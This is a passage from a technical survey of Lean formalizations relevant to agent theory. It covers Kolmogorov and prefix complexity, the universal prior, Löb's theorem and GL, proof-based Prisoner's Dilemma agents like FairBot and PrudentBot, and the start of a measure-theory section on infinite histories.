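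No program can compute `C`. The proof uses Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words describes" itself has under twenty words. Suppose a program could compute `C`. Another program could then take a number `n`, go through all strings in order, and output the first one with complexity above `n`. Apart from `n`, this program has a fixed length, perhaps 1,000 bits. For `n = 2,000`, which takes 11 bits to write, it would output a string of complexity above 2,000 from a description of 1,011 bits, which is a contradiction.

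A program can still approximate `C(x)` from above. It runs all possible programs in parallel and records the length of the shortest one so far that has output `x`. The recorded length eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general method for telling when it has.

### Prefix complexity

Plain complexity has a defect when used to define probabilities. Duve and Roth point out that a plain machine receives the length of its program as extra information, because it can detect where its input ends even though no bit marks the end. Prefix complexity, `K(x)`, removes this extra information by using only machines for which no halting program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, so a machine that reads them bit by bit can always detect where each one ends.

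If such a machine gets its program from fair coin flips, the flips begin with a particular program `p` with probability `2^(−|p|)`, where `|p|` is the length of `p`. They cannot begin with two different halting programs, so the probabilities of all halting programs add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets `2^(−K(x))` serve as a weight for `x`. Plain complexity has no such bound, since a plain machine may halt on every string, and the strings of each length would then add 1 to the total.

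A prefix program has to carry information about its own length. A string of `n` bits therefore has prefix complexity at most about `n + 2 log₂ n`, which allows about 40 extra bits for a million-bit string. But prefix programs can be joined end to end, and prefix complexity characterizes randomness. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every effective statistical test. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, a sequence is random in this sense exactly when there is a constant `c` such that the prefix complexity of its first `n` bits is at least `n − c` for every `n`. No infinite sequence satisfies the same condition for plain complexity.

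### Semimeasures and the universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior, `M`, applies the coin-flip idea to prediction. `M(x)` is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with `x` when its input is a sequence of coin flips. The machine prints its output one bit at a time and never erases. An agent that has observed `x` predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability `M(x1)/M(x)`. This rules out programs whose output does not match the observations, and short programs start with more weight because coin flips are more likely to produce them.

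`M` isn't quite a probability measure. The reason is visible in a toy machine that reads only two flips:

| Flips | Output |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0000… |
| 01 | 0, then nothing more |
| 10 | 0111… |
| 11 | 1111… |

For this machine, `M(0)` is 3/4, while `M(00)` and `M(01)` are 1/4 each. The missing 1/4 comes from the program that prints only one bit. A probability measure on infinite sequences would require `M(00) + M(01) = M(0)`. A semimeasure only has to satisfy `M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)` for every `x` and be at most 1 on the empty string.

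Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 would destroy a useful property of `M`, lower semicomputability. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce, for every `x`, a rising sequence of fractions that converges to the function's value at `x`. For `M`, this program runs more and more programs for longer and adds the weight of each one whose output begins with `x`. The rescaled prior involves ratios of such sums, and a ratio can go up or down as the approximations improve.

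Using lower semicomputable semimeasures as hypotheses also lets a program list them all, as `ν₀, ν₁, …`. The program runs every candidate and ignores any increase that would violate the inequality. No program can list exactly the computable probability measures, because no program can determine which candidates will go on producing values forever. If the weights `wᵢ` are positive, add up to at most 1, and can also be approximated from below by a program, then the weighted sum of the listed semimeasures is a universal semimeasure. It is at least `wᵢ νᵢ(x)` for every `i` and `x`, a property called domination.

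Domination is enough to show that the agent learns. Suppose that a computable probability measure `μ` generates the data and that `M(x) ≥ w μ(x)` for every `x`. The expected value of `ln(μ(x)/M(x))` is then at most `ln(1/w)`, however long `x` is. This expected value is a sum of one term per time step, each at least twice the expected squared difference between the predictions of `M` and `μ` for the next bit. The total expected squared error over all time is therefore at most `½ ln(1/w)`. For an environment of weight `2^(−100)`, this bound is about 35, so the agent's prediction differs from that of `μ` by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 steps on average.

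Mathlib's theorems about probability measures do not apply directly to a semimeasure, because some of the probability is missing. The usual remedy is to treat "the output stops here" as an additional outcome, which gives a probability measure on finite and infinite strings together.

### Formalizations in HOL4 and Coq

Formalization of this theory began outside Lean. In *On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity*, Catt and Norrish (2021) built on the existing model of computation in the proof assistant HOL4 to prove invariance, uncomputability, Kraft's inequality and several basic inequalities between complexities. They describe the theorems as key to proving results about intelligent agents in universal artificial intelligence, the field to which AIXI belongs.

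Lauermann's bachelor's thesis followed in August 2021 and was, to his knowledge, the first formalization in Coq. He proved invariance and uncomputability, then studied the compressible numbers, those whose complexity is smaller than the number itself. A program can list these numbers, but no computable function reduces the halting problem to membership in that list. Lauermann also formalized Martin Kummer's lower bound on the number of incompressible numbers of each length. He only sketched how to formalize Kummer's harder theorem, that a program can decide the halting problem with a fixed batch of questions about compressibility.

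His proofs avoid much of the labour described in the previous section because he used synthetic computability, which treats every function on the natural numbers as computable without a separate proof for each. *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq* (Forster, Kunze and Lauermann, 2022) assumes an abstract universal function instead of a concrete machine. Lean users can reuse the structure of these proofs, but not the assumption that every function is computable, because it contradicts Lean's usual classical logic, as Kjos-Hanssen's axiom did.

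### Milovanov's Lean package

In February 2026, Alexey Milovanov, who does research on Kolmogorov complexity, announced a Lean package for the subject (*Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, Milovanov 2026). It was built on Mathlib's partial recursive functions and contained roughly the material on plain complexity above: a universal machine, invariance, the basic upper bounds, a counting proof that incompressible strings exist, and a proof of uncomputability by Berry's argument.

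By June the library had prefix machines, Kraft's inequality and its converse, lower semicomputable semimeasures, and lemmas on mixtures and domination, according to the Reservoir page *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*. The page described this part as still under development and did not claim an exact version of the coding theorem, which states that the probability that a prefix machine outputs `x` on coin flips equals `2^(−K(x))` up to a constant factor.

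The November description, Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists much more, including Solomonoff induction, algorithmic randomness and prefix complexity with an oracle. One set of theorems concerns a learner that uses a single hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff's agent mixes all of them. After observing `x`, the learner picks the computable measure `Q` that minimizes `3·K(Q) − log₂ Q(x)`, which is three times the complexity of the hypothesis plus the number of bits needed to encode the data under it. On the random sequences of any computable source, the learner's predictions converge to those of the source, and its total squared error is finite. The package also defines complexity classes and machines with limited resources, adding to the two Lean libraries that Senellart and Gnatenko found.

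Some of these formalizations corrected the literature. The package contains a counterexample to a lemma in Milovanov's published proof about the single-hypothesis learner, and others to printed claims in a paper on dynamical systems. The formal proof of a 2014 theorem uses a modified construction because the printed one appears to have a gap, though the original authors have not confirmed this.

The package formalizes only selected results from the textbook by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin. A table in the repository matches the book's items with Lean theorems and marks those without one, so readers can check a textbook theorem there before citing it. For agent theory, a more serious gap is that the November description lists only prediction of sequences that the agent observes, and mentions no environments that respond to the agent's actions.

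Outsiders can build on the package, as Fengqi Hou did in *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (2026). The paper settled three open problems about information distance posed by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. The information distance between two strings is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns either one into the other. Hou used the package's definition of conditional prefix complexity (the complexity of one string when the program also receives another), its Levin–Schnorr theorem and its rule for the complexity of a pair. By the first section's grades, the package has reached "main theorems proved" for both plain and prefix complexity.

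Mathlib, by contrast, seems to have no definition of either. The package's description lists no contribution to Mathlib, and Hou had to take his definitions from the package. Mathlib came closer to including Kraft's inequality. Gershuni (2026), in *Kraft's Inequality and Converse*, proposed a version for finite codes in January and, two days later, posted a generalization to any objects whose lengths add when the objects are multiplied. Other Mathlib users welcomed the theorem, but the proposal was still pending in mid-February, and one user was unsure whether Mathlib had a definition of prefix codes.

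In the same discussion, Matt Diamond asked whether the theorem would allow a definition of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal prefix machine halts when its input is random coin flips. He then noted that one could define it already, and that Kraft's inequality would show that the defining sum converges. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum of real numbers that doesn't converge, so without Kraft's inequality nobody could rule out that the formal constant was 0.

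It is unclear how much of the package AI wrote. Neither Milovanov's announcement nor the November description mentions AI, although the package grew quickly. Gershuni reported using AI assistants extensively, and ChatGPT wrote all the Lean code that accompanies Hou's paper, while Hou checked that the main formal statements matched his own. The repository for Milovanov's package has an audit script that searches for `sorry` and unwanted axioms. The package also derives textbook theorems from its definitions, which is good evidence that the definitions are right.

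The package stays close to Mathlib's current version. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) lists releases for Lean 4.33.1 and 4.28 in September and one for Lean 4.35 on 15 November, when Mathlib was one version ahead.

### Constants and logarithms in theorems about agents

Most theorems in this theory hold only up to an additive constant, because the choice of machine is arbitrary. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) gives a construction that shows how much the choice can change individual complexities. It takes an optimal machine `V` and defines a machine `U` that runs `V` on `p` when its program is 100 zeros followed by `p`. `U` is still optimal, and its programs that begin with 1 are free for any other use. If the program 1 outputs a chosen string, that string has complexity 1 on `U`, while every other string is 100 bits more complex than it was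 on `V`.

An agent that uses `U` may therefore treat an absurd hypothesis as the simplest. Whether this matters depends on the theorem. If `U` makes the shortest description of the true environment 100 bits longer, the bound on total squared error grows by about 35, and the agent's predictions still converge. The choice of machine matters more for a claim about the first 1,000 steps. Total squared error over those steps can't exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound adds no information once the environment's complexity, including the constant, exceeds about 2,900 bits. A theorem that the agent prefers one particular environment to another can be false for a different machine.

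Even the answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on the machine. A string is random for `U` if its plain complexity on `U` is at least its length. Milovanov proved that for some optimal `U`, no polynomial-time program can solve the halting problem by querying the set of strings random for `U`. Earlier work constructed another optimal machine for which such a program exists. A formal statement about an agent therefore has to specify whether it holds for every optimal machine or only for some, a detail that papers sometimes omit.

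Other theorems have a logarithmic error, which grows with the length of the strings. For a history of a million steps, `log₂ n` is about 20 bits. This is negligible when averaged over the steps, but the prior uses complexities as exponents, so a 20-bit error changes a weight by a factor of about a million. A proof that needs an agent's weight on a hypothesis to within a constant factor therefore cannot use a lemma with a logarithmic error.

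The complexity of a pair, `K(x, y)`, equals `K(x)` plus the complexity of `y` given both `x` and the number `K(x)`, up to a constant. Leaving out that number makes the error logarithmic. Hou needed the constant error to show that the number of strings lying nearly on a shortest path between two given strings has a bound that does not depend on how far apart the two are. It follows that no set of strings can reproduce the distances between all the integers with a bounded error, because the number of strings between two distant members of the set would exceed that bound. With a logarithmic error, the bound would grow with the distance, and the argument could fail.

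A smaller complication is that subtraction in Lean's `ENat` stops at zero, as it does for natural numbers, so `3 − 5` is 0. Where a paper moves a complexity to the other side of an inequality without comment, a formalizer usually has to restate the result using only addition.

### Incompleteness without a concrete arithmetic

Berry's argument also limits what an agent can prove. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal theory whose theorems a program can list and which can verify that a given program outputs a given string. Each such theory has a number `L` for which it never proves `C(x) > L` for any particular string `x`, although the inequality holds for all but finitely many strings.

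*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) sketches the proof. Given `n`, a program lists the theory's theorems until it finds one stating that a specific string has complexity above `n`, then outputs that string. For large `n`, the program and `n` together take fewer than `n` bits, so the string's complexity is below `n`. The theory can also prove this by following the computation, so it would be inconsistent. An agent that adopts a hypothesis only after proving that no shorter program produces its observations will therefore never adopt one much longer than `L` bits.

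Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used the same idea to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which such a theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic. At least one string of `L + 1` bits has complexity above `L`, because there are too few shorter programs to produce them all. If there were exactly one, the theory could prove that every other string has a short program, and so prove that the remaining one is complex, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. So there must be at least two, by the same reasoning at least three, and so on. A theory that could prove its own consistency could carry out this argument itself until no strings were left, and would therefore be inconsistent.

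Milovanov's package has results of both kinds, but they are for an abstract formal system that is assumed to have certain properties. Applying them to an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, would require proving that Peano arithmetic has each property. This includes expressing "the complexity of `x` is above `n`" as an arithmetical sentence and, for the second theorem, showing that the theory can prove facts about its own proofs. Such a proof would also show that a real theory can satisfy the assumptions, since the theorems would be vacuous if none could. The natural place to attempt the proof is a concrete formalization of Peano arithmetic in Lean, which the next section covers.

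## Provability logic and Löb's theorem

The programs in the first row of the table in the first section each cooperate after finding a proof that the other will. Stating this in Lean requires a formal theory in which the programs search for proofs, and a sentence of that theory that means "such a proof exists". The usual theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which the incompleteness theorems in the previous section also need.

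### Provability as a sentence of arithmetic

Sentences of PA are about natural numbers, so they can refer to formulas and proofs only through number codes, called Gödel numbers. A program can check whether `d` codes a proof of the sentence with code `n`, and a formula of PA can express this check. The provability predicate is the formula "some `d` codes a proof of the sentence with code `n`". Logicians write `□A` for this predicate applied to the code of the sentence `A`. Since `□A` is also a sentence of PA, it can appear inside another box.

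Martin Löb formulated three conditions that this predicate meets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts:

1. If PA proves `A`, then PA proves `□A`.
2. PA proves `□(A → B) → (□A → □B)`.
3. PA proves `□A → □□A`.

The first condition holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can check step by step. The second holds because a proof of `A → B` and a proof of `A` combine into a proof of `B`. The third is the first formalized in PA, and it usually takes the most work to prove. PA does not prove `□A → A` for every `A`, even though all these sentences are true if PA proves only truths.

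The formula chosen to express provability affects what PA can prove about it. Rosser's predicate counts a proof of `A` only if no proof of "not `A`" has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, this predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as the standard one, but PA can prove that a contradiction is unprovable only in Rosser's sense. Two agents could therefore search for the same theorems but differ in what they can prove about themselves.

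### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves `□A → A`, then PA proves `A`. The proof uses the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, arithmetic's counterpart of the recursion theorem. The lemma provides, for any formula with one free variable, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to that formula applied to the sentence's own code. Here it gives a sentence `S` equivalent to `□S → A`. PA then proves each of these lines:

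```
1.  S ↔ (□S → A)         choice of S
2.  □S → □(□S → A)       line 1, conditions 1 and 2
3.  □S → (□□S → □A)      line 2, condition 2
4.  □S → □□S             condition 3
5.  □S → □A              lines 3 and 4
6.  □S → A               line 5 and the assumption □A → A
7.  S                    lines 1 and 6
8.  □S                   line 7, condition 1
9.  A                    lines 6 and 8
```

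Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where `A` is a contradiction, written `⊥`. Then `□⊥ → ⊥` means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove `⊥`.

### GL and its Kripke models

Gödel-Löb logic, or GL, keeps only the laws of `□`. Its formulas are built from variables, `⊥`, the usual connectives and `□`. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, condition 2, and Löb's theorem written as `□(□A → A) → □A`. Its rules let one infer `B` from `A → B` and `A`, and `□A` from a theorem `A`. Condition 3 follows from these axioms and rules.

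A Kripke model for GL is a set of worlds, a relation that gives each world its successors, and a truth value for every variable at every world. `□A` is true at a world if `A` is true at all its successors. The relation must be transitive and have no infinite paths. To see that Löb's axiom holds in such a model, suppose `□(□A → A)` is true at a world `w`, but `A` is false at some successor of `w`. Because there are no infinite paths, `w` has a successor `v` where `A` is false but none of whose own successors make `A` false. Then `□A` is true at `v`, and since `□A → A` is also true there, so is `A`, which is a contradiction.

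GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite model of this kind. A program can therefore decide whether a formula is a theorem by searching trees of bounded depth for a counterexample. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the search needs only polynomial memory but may take a long time for large formulas.

Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves every translation of it into arithmetic. A translation replaces each variable with an arithmetical sentence and each box with the provability predicate. It is routine to show that PA proves every translation of a theorem of GL, because PA satisfies GL's axioms and rules under translation. For the converse, Solovay took a finite countermodel to a formula that GL does not prove and constructed arithmetical sentences that simulate its worlds. These sentences yield a translation that PA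 does not prove.

Checking small finite models can therefore settle questions about what PA proves about its own proofs. If a formula holds in all of these models, PA proves every translation of it. If it fails in one, PA leaves some translation unproved, though perhaps not the one of interest. A formula without variables has only one translation, so the check determines whether PA proves it.

### Saitou and Noguchi's Lean development

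Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report sorry-free proofs of both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and Solovay's theorem. The incompleteness proofs date from September 2024 and the proof of Solovay's theorem from April 2025, and none of the three used AI-generated code. The work builds on Mathlib but belongs to a separate project, Formalized Formal Logic. The paper describes two repositories, one for arithmetic and one for provability logic. By 20 November 2026, Reservoir listed both subjects in a single package, *Foundation*.

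A direct formal proof of the second incompleteness theorem is unwieldy because it requires reasoning about one proof system inside another, which is itself defined in Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoid most of this by working with models. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all of the theory's models. To show that the weak arithmetic `IΣ₁` proves a sentence, they therefore take an arbitrary model of `IΣ₁` and prove in ordinary Lean that the sentence is true there. `IΣ₁` allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas, which state roughly that some number passes a mechanical check.

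The model may contain infinitely large "numbers", so Lean's own induction does not apply to it. Each induction in the proof must instead use a property defined by a formula of the right complexity. The tactic Aesop finds most of these definitions automatically. Saitou and Noguchi represent formulas and proofs by treating a number as the set of positions of the 1s in its binary expansion. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it represents the set {0, 2, 3}. A general theorem then turns recursive definitions, such as the definition of a proof, into predicates of the required complexity.

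Saitou and Noguchi also separate the three conditions from the predicate that satisfies them. In Lean, a `Provability` is any formula that meets condition 1, and conditions 2 and 3 are additional assumptions that a theorem can include. They prove Löb's theorem once for any formula that meets all three conditions in a theory with the diagonal lemma, then construct the standard predicate and show that it meets them. This also keeps users from mistaking one predicate for another. For example, the general theorem doesn't apply to Rosser's predicate, because nobody can prove both additional assumptions for it.

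The development also connects to Mathlib's computability theory. Using Carneiro's definition of a computable predicate, Saitou and Noguchi prove that no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA. They also prove that arithmetic can represent every recursively enumerable set by a formula that is provable for exactly the members of the set. The pairs of a string `x` and a number `n` with `C(x) ≤ n` form such a set, so this result should provide the arithmetical sentence that Chaitin's theorem needs. Someone would still have to join this development to Milovanov's package.

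Saitou and Noguchi prove that several proof systems and classes of finite models for GL all give the same theorems. They also prove the modal fixed-point theorem, which says that if every occurrence of `p` in `A(p)` is inside a box, then `p ↔ A(p)` has a solution that does not contain `p`, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For `p ↔ ¬□p`, which describes a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, the solution is `¬□⊥`, the statement that the theory is consistent.

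They also formalized Lev Beklemishev's classification of provability logics, which covers what one theory `U` proves about provability in another theory `T`. The logic of the pair consists of the modal formulas for which every translation, with the box read as "provable in `T`", is a theorem of `U`. If `U` consists of every true sentence of arithmetic and `T` proves only truths, the logic is GL plus `□A → A`, without the rule that turns a theorem `A` into `□A`. An agent that uses a strong theory to predict an agent with a weaker one needs results of this kind.

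### Earlier formalizations and remaining gaps

Formal proofs of incompleteness go back to Natarajan Shankar's work in 1986. According to Saitou and Noguchi, no earlier work had proved both incompleteness theorems fully within arithmetic. Russell O'Connor's Rocq development assumed some facts needed for the second theorem as axioms. Lawrence Paulson proved the second theorem in Isabelle, using a theory of finite sets, which makes coding easier. Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel, also in Isabelle, had already used an abstract provability predicate. Janis Bailitis proved Löb's theorem in Rocq and, building on Paulson's work, in Isabelle. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier formal proof of Solovay's theorem in any system.

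In modal logic, HOL Light and Rocq are ahead of Lean in some respects. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi formalized the completeness of GL in HOL Light, with a proof search that users can run as a tactic. Saitou and Noguchi formalized the same method in Lean, but their version cannot run as a tactic because of how they proved that it terminates. In Rocq, Rajeev Goré, Revantha Ramanayake and Ian Shillito verified an algorithm that removes detours (cuts) from GL proofs, while the Lean development proves only that a proof without them exists.

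Saitou and Noguchi list two results whose proofs still contain `sorry`. One is that a particular logic between GL and the logic of true arithmetic is the provability logic of some pair of theories. The other is the uniform version of Solovay's theorem, in which a single choice of arithmetical sentences refutes every non-theorem of GL. Proving the first requires partial truth predicates, which define truth for sentences of limited complexity. The library lacks these, as well as reflection principles, which assert that a theory's theorems are true, and the theory of interpreting one formal theory in another. Researchers who study agents that trust their successors' proofs would need the reflection principles.

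### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a player called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looks just as consistent.

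Let `p` be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and `q` the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". From the definition of FairBot, PA proves `p ↔ □q` and `q ↔ □p`. The rest takes four steps:

1. PA proves `(p ∧ q) → p` and `(p ∧ q) → q`. By conditions 1 and 2, it also proves `□(p ∧ q) → (□p ∧ □q)`.
2. By the definitions, `□q` implies `p` and `□p` implies `q`.
3. Together these give `□(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q)`.
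4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves `p ∧ q`.

Both players therefore find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate. If the players have identical code, a shorter argument is enough, because `p` and `q` are the same sentence. Then `□p → p` holds by definition, and Löb's theorem gives `p`. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this shorter argument. The longer argument applies to FairBots written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that the players may also search in different formal theories, provided a suitable common part of those theories can prove the steps above.

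The result depends on which action requires a proof. If each player defected exactly when it proved that the other would defect, the same four steps would show that both defect.

One can also check the result in Kripke models. The following Lean file does so without any library:

```lean
theorem fairbots_cooperate (W : Type) (R : W → W → Prop)
    (wf : WellFounded fun v w => R w v) (p q : W → Prop)
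    (hp : ∀ w, p w ↔ ∀ v, R w v → q v)
    (hq : ∀ w, q w ↔ ∀ v, R w v → p v) :
    ∀ w, p w ∧ q w :=
  fun w => wf.induction w fun w ih =>
    ⟨(hp w).2 fun v hv => (ih v hv).2,
     (hq w).2 fun v hv => (ih v hv).1⟩
```

`W` is the type of worlds, and `R w v` means that `w` sees `v`. The assumption `wf` rules out endless paths, and `hp` and `hq` are the assumptions that `p ↔ □q` and `q ↔ □p` hold at every world. The proof is by induction. If both players cooperate at every world that `w` sees, then `□p` and `□q` are true at `w`, so both players cooperate at `w` too. The theorem is about worlds, and turning it into a theorem about proofs requires formalizing the link between GL and PA.

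### PrudentBot and other modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

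Both players are modal agents, meaning that their actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour, either towards themselves or towards simpler modal agents. The `mirror` player from the section on computability is not a modal agent, because it distinguishes programs that behave identically. When two modal agents play each other, substituting one definition into the other gives an equation of the form `p ↔ A(p)`, and the modal fixed-point theorem gives a variable-free formula that solves it.

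For such formulas, checking worlds in a single line is enough, where world 0 sees nothing and world `n` sees all the worlds numbered below `n`. Saitou and Noguchi formalized the theorem that justifies this shortcut. The table shows the results for several matches.

| Match | Solution for "the first player cooperates" | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Always true | True | True | True | Cooperates |
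| FairBot against CooperateBot | Always true | True | True | True | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | `□⊥` | True | False | False | Defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Always true | True | True | True | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | Always true | True | True | True | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | `□□⊥` | True | True | False | Defects |

If a solution is true at every world, PA proves that the player cooperates. If it is false from some world onwards, the player defects, but PA needs a consistency assumption to prove this. For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves `⊥`, which PA+1 can rule out but PA cannot. PrudentBot's second test therefore uses PA+1. With PA alone, PrudentBot could not verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and it would refuse to cooperate with FairBot or with a copy of itself.

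PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third player. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and the agent then cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot.

### What a Lean theory of modal agents would need

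Neither the paper by Saitou and Noguchi nor Foundation's list of contents mentions modal agents. Most of the mathematics is nevertheless in place:

| Needed | In Saitou and Noguchi's development |
|---|---|
| Agents as formulas with one free variable, applied to an opponent's code | Yes, as a type of formulas with codes and substitution |
| An agent whose definition mentions its own code | Yes, by a diagonal lemma for formulas with free variables |
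| Two sentences that refer to each other, such as `p ↔ □q` and `q ↔ □p` | Yes, by a diagonal lemma for finite families of sentences |
| A solution to the modal equation for a match | Yes, by the fixed-point theorem for GL |
| Transfer from GL to PA | Yes, as the routine half of Solovay's theorem |
| Modal agents, and a proof that their formulas determine every match | No |
| A tactic that decides formulas of GL | No |

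The equivalence `p ↔ □q` holds for two particular sentences of PA but is not a theorem of GL. A formalizer therefore has to prove in GL that the two equivalences and their boxed versions imply `p ∧ q`, then translate the whole implication into PA. PA proves the equivalences, so by condition 1 it also proves the boxed versions. For two FairBots, a formalizer can skip GL and apply the Lean version of Löb's theorem directly.

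Defining FairBot also requires a lemma that the library's arithmetical substitution behaves correctly when one agent's code is put into another's formula. None of this needs new mathematics, so it seems an expert could do it in weeks. It also seems suitable for an AI prover, with an expert checking the definitions.

Once someone has defined modal agents, a good test for a prover would be a claim whose proof Barasz and colleagues only sketch. It concerns a family of cautious FairBots, indexed by a number `K`. They claim that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with these FairBots once `K` is large enough. Their first open problem is whether there is a natural definition of an optimal modal agent. The obvious definition fails because an opponent can punish any feature of a player's behaviour, such as defecting against DefectBot, and a larger library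 would not remove that obstacle.

### Agents that can only search short proofs

FairBot, as defined above, is a formula, not a program that always halts. It defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and if there is none, a search through all proofs would never end. Barasz and colleagues suggest a version that checks every proof up to a fixed length and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. They state that, by a bounded version of Löb's theorem, two of these players cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough.

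Löb's theorem does not hold if its `□` is simply replaced by `□ₖ`, where `□ₖA` means "`A` has a proof of at most `k` characters". For a fixed `k`, PA can check all the proofs up to that length. If PA is consistent, none of them proves `⊥`, so PA proves `□ₖ⊥ → ⊥`. If Löb's theorem held for `□ₖ`, PA would then prove `⊥`.

Andrew Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) solves this by letting the limit vary. Suppose PA proves that, for every `k`, if the sentence `A(k)` has a proof of length at most `f(k)`, then `A(k)` is true. If `f` grows fast enough, PA proves `A(k)` for every sufficiently large `k`. This doesn't lead to a contradiction when `A(k)` is always `⊥`, because PA would first have to prove that `⊥` has no proof of any length, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

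The proof follows the nine lines above and tracks proof length. Each use of conditions 1 to 3 produces a longer proof, and `f(k)` must leave room for the increase. Line 7 is a single general proof for all `k`. Applying it to a particular `k` adds only about as many characters as `k` has digits, so for large `k` the resulting proof fits within the limit and line 8 follows.

Saitou and Noguchi have formalized part of what this requires. Their restricted provability predicate means "has a proof with a code below `f(e)`", for a suitable function `f` and a fixed number `e`. Because a proof of `n` characters has a code of roughly `2ⁿ`, a limit on codes also limits proof length. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "I have no proof with a code below `f(e)`". They prove that this sentence is true and has a proof in PA, but no proof with a code below `f(e)`.

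This sentence also shows why their abstract Löb's theorem does not cover restricted provability. PA proves the sentence, and therefore proves that the restricted predicate does not hold of it, but Condition 1 would require PA to prove the opposite. A formal version of Critch's theorem would therefore need new versions of the three conditions that state how much each step lengthens a proof and treat the length limit as a variable inside the formulas. The diagonal lemma with free variables can already produce the sentence for line 1. The rest will probably take more work than the unbounded theory of modal agents, because the results depend on how the library represents a proof.

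If the players are to be actual programs, the formalization also needs a link between Mathlib's `Code` and sentences of PA. PA must prove that a given program outputs "cooperate" whenever it does, and must also prove the general statement that a player cooperates if a short enough proof exists. Proving the general statement requires formalizing in PA how the player's search works.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean library for games between players with limited proof search, and presents it as the first Lean 4 formalization of such games. The library contains nine programs and 45 theorems about the outcomes when they play each other or themselves, and it uses these outcomes to find Nash equilibria of the game in which players choose programs. Combining it with Foundation would first require comparing their definitions of a proof, because a theorem about search in one proof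 system does not carry over to PA without a further argument. Another Lean project, *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras), covers agents that cannot read each other's code and obtains cooperation from binding commitments.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* presents 45 theorems with proofs written by hand, and describes an AI pipeline built afterward that proved 40 of them again without help. This fits the view that provers do well on agent theorems once someone has supplied the definitions, but the evidence is limited because every theorem was about particular programs and already had a proof.

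## Markov kernels, infinite histories and martingales

The agents in the previous section play a single game against a known opponent. AIXI and most other learning agents act and observe forever, and many theorems about them concern long-run behavior, such as whether the agent's predictions converge. Stating these theorems in Lean requires probabilities on infinite histories, which are endless sequences of alternating actions and observations.

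### Measures, filtrations and PMFs

Even if each observation is 0 or 1, there are uncountably many infinite histories. If a fair coin determines every observation, the first `n` observations match those of any given history with probability `2^(−n)`, so every infinite history has probability 0. The probabilities of individual histories therefore don't describe the distribution.

Measure theory instead assigns probabilities to sets of histories, such as all those in which the first observation is 1. A σ-algebra is a collection of sets that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. A measure gives each member of the σ-algebra, called a measurable set, a size from 0 to infinity, and the size of a countable union of non-overlapping measurable sets is the sum of their sizes. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1. For infinite histories, the usual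 σ-algebra is the smallest one that contains every set defined by a condition on finitely many steps. It also contains long-run events such as "the average reward converges", because they can be expressed using countably many such conditions.

A filtration represents what an agent has learned by each step. It is a growing sequence of σ-algebras `F₀, F₁, …`, where `Fₙ` contains the events that are determined by the history up to step `n`. For example, the event "the observation at step 3 is 1" belongs to `F₃` but not to `F₂`.

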